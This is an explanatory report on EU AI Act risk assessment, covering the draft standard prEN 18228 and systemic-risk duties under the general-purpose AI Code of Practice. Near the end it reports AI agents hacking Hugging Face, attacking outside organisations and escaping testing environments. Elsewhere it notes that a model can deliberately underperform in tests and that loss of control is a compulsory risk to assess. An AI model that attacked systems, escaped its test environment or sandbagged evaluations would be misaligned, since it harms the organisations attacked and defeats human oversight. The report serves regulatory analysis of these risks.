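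The draft changes whose loss counts, but as in ISO 31000, a company's management still sets the limit on acceptable risk. The word "objective" constrains that choice, and an annex covers the evidence that providers can use to support their criteria. Another annex, on fundamental rights, covers how their protection varies and how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with them. But both annexes are informative, which in a standard means that they contain no requirements. Two providers of similar recruitment tools could probably follow the draft and arrive at different limits.

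The provider's freedom to set its own criteria may cause trouble when the European Commission reviews the finished standard. The Commission says its checklist covers whether a standard leaves "no room for arbitrary choices" and whether its requirements concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. The draft's clause on the competence of personnel may therefore also be a problem. Neither the criteria nor the clause necessarily disqualifies the standard. Article 9 itself requires a process, and the JRC accepted that a general standard cannot prescribe particular measures for every system, although it wanted clear requirements on processes and outcomes.

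### Should private bodies write rules about rights?

CEN and CENELEC have long written standards for products such as machinery, where engineers can test whether a guard keeps a hand away from a blade. In December 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, asked the Commission whether it was risky to entrust questions of fundamental rights to private stakeholders. The European Commission (2025) conceded that including such rights in product safety law "might appear as a new challenge". It added that its request to CEN and CENELEC emphasises an inclusive process and the need for expertise in rights.

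The group complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, arguing that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so the public should be able to see who writes them and how, and that a few large companies dominate the work. In the letter opening the inquiry, the Ombudsman noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The recruitment tool shows why the two are hard to separate. Whether to report errors across all applicants or within each ethnic group is a technical question about metrics, and it also determines whether anyone sees the 2% or the 20%.

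In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission defended the process on several grounds:

- It advises the committee, reviews each finished standard and can refuse to cite it. The European Parliament and member states can object even after citation.
- In a March 2025 survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.
- The work needs technical knowledge that industry has. Conflict-of-interest rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups would shut out AI providers.

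The power to refuse a standard is the strongest of these safeguards, although the Commission said that it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. The survey is weaker evidence, because a headcount does not measure influence and the Commission has no official statistics on whom the experts work for. The Commission also acknowledged that groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment still struggle with the length and cost of standards work. But the convenor of the working group responsible for the risk management standard comes from Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, so large technology firms do not hold every important post.

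In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman observed that the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The court had not decided whether this interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argued that draft standards are not part of EU law and that releasing preparatory papers would commercially harm the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

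The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) records that the Ombudsman found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and suggested how to do so.

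That is a fairly good result for the Commission, but the Ombudsman was judging only how it supervises the process, not whether private bodies should write such rules at all. The draft also changes the objection somewhat. If prEN 18228 keeps its present form, each provider, rather than JTC 21, will first decide how much discrimination is acceptable, and a market surveillance authority or a court may correct that decision later. People who want this decided democratically have at least as much reason to worry about this arrangement as about the committee.

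### The standards and deadlines in December 2026

The first harmonised standard for the Act covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the standard became applicable on 14 October, when the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore claim a presumption of conformity with the quality management requirements the standard covers. This does not establish that the provider's risk assessment meets Article 9, because a company with excellent procedures for approving documents could still list the wrong harms in its risk register.

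The Commission cited EN 18286 even though that standard sets requirements for an organisation's management system, which suggests that the Commission does not apply its checklist strictly. The clause on competence in prEN 18228 is therefore unlikely, on its own, to stop the Commission from citing prEN 18228.

prEN 18228 itself is unfinished. After the public comment stage, the members of CEN and CENELEC have to vote on it, and the Commission then has to assess and cite it. Until that happens it gives no presumption of conformity, and CEN-CENELEC warn that the text may change without notice.

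Delays like this are one reason the high-risk rules do not apply yet. In 2024 the JRC called it crucial to have the standards well before August 2026, when the first of those rules were due to take effect. In recital 2 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union blamed the late standards and slow preparations in the member states for a heavier compliance burden than expected. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) and postponed the rules to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

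If the standards fail, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications", which are its own technical rules and also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, but said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

A provider preparing now should write its assessment against Article 9 itself. The draft standard is still worth using for its chain from hazard to harm and its list of records to keep, as long as the provider notes which version it used and rechecks the assessment when the final text appears. The recruitment tool's provider has until December 2027 to do this under the AI Act, but EU equality law already applies, so applicants the tool rejects before then can sue.

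## Assessing the systemic risk of a general-purpose AI model

Suppose 500 companies sell recruitment tools like the one in the previous sections, and the bias comes from a language model that all the tools run on. If each tool wrongly rejects 2,000 people a year, together they wrongly reject a million. Each company can test and adjust its own tool, but only the model's provider can retrain the model. The AI Act therefore also regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers of the most advanced ones must assess "systemic risk".

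Systemic risk is a risk in the Act's sense, so the assessor still has to consider the probability and severity of harm. But the harm may come through thousands of products and may affect society as a whole.

### The definition in Article 3(65)

Under Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises as models improve. An ability to find software flaws that was exceptional in 2024 may be ordinary in 2026, and a risk specific to it could then fall outside the definition even if it is just as dangerous as before.

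The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects. The Act sets no figure for "significant". The word "market" fits the Act's aim of improving the internal market, but it can hardly limit the risk to financial losses, since most of the negative effects listed in the definition are not financial.

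The Act's definition of systemic risk covers negative effects on safety, public health, public security and fundamental rights, and on society as a whole. This list adds public security and society to the health, safety and fundamental rights that the rules for high-risk systems protect. The use of "public health" rather than "health" also suggests harm to populations. Dangerous medical advice given to one patient is probably not a systemic risk, but the same advice given to millions could be.

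Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's provider through the companies that build on it to their customers. The bias that the 500 recruitment tools share easily meets this condition. It is much less clear that the bias is specific to high-impact capabilities, because older and weaker models are biased too.

### Which models the rules cover

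Article 51 (reproduced by activeMind.legal) classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

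The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude measure of the risk it poses. Recital 111, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for the initial threshold to be adjusted as technology changes and supplemented with benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* opens with a statement from the experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for these models. They assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

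The threshold can also miss capable models. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that performed well with much less computation. The Commission could still designate such a model based on criteria such as its number of users.

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure against attack. The article does not specify how to do this, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 fills much of that gap for providers that choose to sign it. However, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence to it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

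### Identifying the risks

A signatory must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm**, for example if the model makes it much easier to develop a weapon.
- **Loss of control**, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence**, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation** of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

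For other risks, the signatory starts from five types of risk that repeat the interests in Article 3(65). It must draw on a list of examples, including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment or to democratic processes, concentration of power, and child sexual abuse material. To decide which of these risks are systemic, it considers three "essential characteristics" that restate the definition. The first is whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.

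Signatories must therefore consider the wider list, but they have to analyse a risk on it only if they conclude that it is systemic. They then write scenarios describing how each systemic risk could lead to harm.

### Do fundamental rights keep equal weight?

Fundamental rights are one of the five types of risk, but none of the four compulsory risks is mainly about rights, although the Code notes that one of them, manipulation, could undermine rights. The treatment of fundamental rights was one of the main disputes during the drafting. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination from the compulsory list to one labelled optional.

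The drafters relied mainly on the wording of the definition of systemic risk. In their statement, they call the link to the most advanced capabilities its "core component", and AI systems discriminated long before today's most advanced models existed. In the third draft, they also argued that other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, deal better with the optional risks. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, raised a different objection, that even the compulsory list would shut out smaller developers and researchers.

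The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, makes the opposing case in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It points out that Article 3(65) names fundamental rights and that Recital 110 mentions harmful bias and privacy. It also argues that a model's reach can turn a familiar harm into a systemic one, as with the 500 recruitment tools. The Act's lead negotiators publicly took a similar view. CDT also cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against it, so at least some harms to rights seem to grow with capability.

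CDT also found gaps in the other laws. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 9 of the AI Act covers only risks that a system's provider can reasonably reduce, which CDT thought would exclude bias in the underlying model. This slightly overstates the gap, because a recruitment company can switch to another model or correct the rankings. But it cannot retrain the model, and it may know little about the training data.

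The phrase "specific to" has to exclude some harms, or every harm from a popular model would be systemic. But this does not mean that harms to rights rarely qualify. For example, if a new model could infer people's illnesses from scattered public posts far better than its predecessors, the loss of privacy would be specific to an advanced capability.

The final Code allows for that case. It no longer calls the wider list optional, and it requires acceptance criteria for every risk that the signatory identifies as systemic. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on rights, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* criticised the drafters for still putting the private sector's interests ahead of stronger protection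 for rights. Both have a point, since the final procedure includes rights but lets a provider conclude that no risk to them is systemic. An assessor who reaches that conclusion should explain it for each right, because the signatory has to describe its identification process to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models.

### Estimating probability and severity

The Code requires signatories to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. They first collect information from sources such as incident databases and interviews, test the model, and work out the steps by which harm could occur. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model too. Signatories can give their estimate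 as a label such as "moderate", a grid, or a range of percentages and euros.

Estimates like these usually rely on how often a harm has occurred, but some of these harms never have. Suppose ten advanced models have each been on the market for three years and none has enabled a mass-casualty biological attack. With no attacks in 30 model-years, the 95% upper bound on the probability of an attack is nearly 10% per model-year. If an attack would kill 10,000 people, each model's expected toll is between zero and about 950 deaths a year. That range is too wide to guide a decision, and it assumes the next model will be no more dangerous than the last ten.

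The formula is also hard to apply because a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. The recruitment tool's provider could count applicants, but a model's provider cannot list everyone the model might affect. Much of the danger also comes from people who deliberately misuse the model and look for ways around its safeguards. The Code therefore relies on scenarios and expected uses, and signatories have to explain their assumptions about both.

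### Capability tiers

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories usually set tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities". The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For biological weapons, a tier might be that novices can complete a laboratory task with the model's help but fail without it. The provider could test this by comparing volunteers who use the model with volunteers who don't. The provider's safety framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk, lists the safeguards needed at each tier.

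The main advantage of defining risk tiers by capability is that a provider can measure a capability before release, without waiting for an attack. It can also define the tiers before it sees the test results. As in the severity-first approach to Article 9, the provider still considers a catastrophic harm even if nobody can say how likely it is.

But a capability is closer to a hazard than to a risk. To get from one to the other, the assessor needs something like this:

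Extra attacks per year = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × increase in success rate

If there are 10 attempted attacks a year, safeguards stop 90% of them, and the model raises the success rate of the rest from 1% to 5%, the model adds an average of 0.04 successful attacks a year, or one every 25 years. With 100 attempts a year, it adds 0.4, or one every two and a half years. The model is in the same tier in both cases, and the tier also does not show how many people an attack would kill.

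Providers also write their own tiers. If a model reaches the top one, the provider can add another above it and still meet the requirement to have a tier the model hasn't reached. The Code limits this by requiring signatories to justify how their tiers keep risk acceptable and to add a safety margin for weak tests and failing safeguards. It doesn't set the acceptable level of risk, so providers have much the same freedom as under the draft standard for high-risk systems.

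Risk tiers work poorly for discrimination, because models already discriminate and the harm grows gradually with use. For risks other than the four that every signatory to the Code of Practice must assess, a signatory may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For the 500 recruitment tools, a limit on the error rate within each ethnic group would make more sense.

### Whose harm do company frameworks count?

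OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the Code's signatories, had safety frameworks before the Code was final. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as of May 2025, set capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research.

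Both frameworks dealt with harm to the public rather than the company's own losses, so they are closer to the Act than to a typical ISO 31000 register. Neither had a threshold for discrimination or privacy. These are early versions, so they do not show how the companies comply with the Code today.

The same emphasis appears in a template by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The template draws primarily on the Code and is written for a hypothetical developer concerned with "potential catastrophic risks". A company that adopts such a template still has to work through the Code's wider list. California's SB 53, by contrast, writes the narrow focus into law, because its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

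### Mitigating and reporting

Signatories may proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and assess the risks again, and if necessary restrict, withhold or recall the model. Possible safeguards include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, blocking some requests and giving access only to vetted users. These safeguards must withstand attempts to defeat them. Signatories must also protect the model from theft.

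Signatories should give the AI Office a report by the time they release a model, explaining why its risks are acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. The Office may allow them to submit the report up to 15 business days late. For their most capable models, they generally update the report at least every six months.

Providers must also report serious incidents. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A provider may therefore have to report a rights violation even though it did not have to assess that risk in advance.

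Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets these duties and offers a checklist.

Experience with ISO 31000 helps most here. The Code defines systemic risk management as "coordinated processes and measures to direct an organisation with regard to systemic risk", which closely resembles ISO's definition of risk management. As under Article 9, a company can reuse its committees and reporting lines, but the risk they manage is harm to the public.

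### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate the models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

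The questions soon became more pointed, after OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face and both OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain attacks on outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

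By late November the Commission was still gathering information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked both companies further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and changes to risk assessment and security. The newsletter also summarises an open letter that urged the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on self-declarations. That criticism applies especially to capability tiers, since the provider sets them and runs most of the tests.

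The incidents also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Providers could argue that it does not, because Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Code, however, covers development before release. It is voluntary and cannot extend the Act, but a signatory that ignored this part would find it harder to rely on the Code as evidence of compliance.

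As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard to settle such details for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated. The Commission presents the Code as a comparable tool, but only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows the Code fully may therefore still have to defend its judgement that a risk is acceptable.
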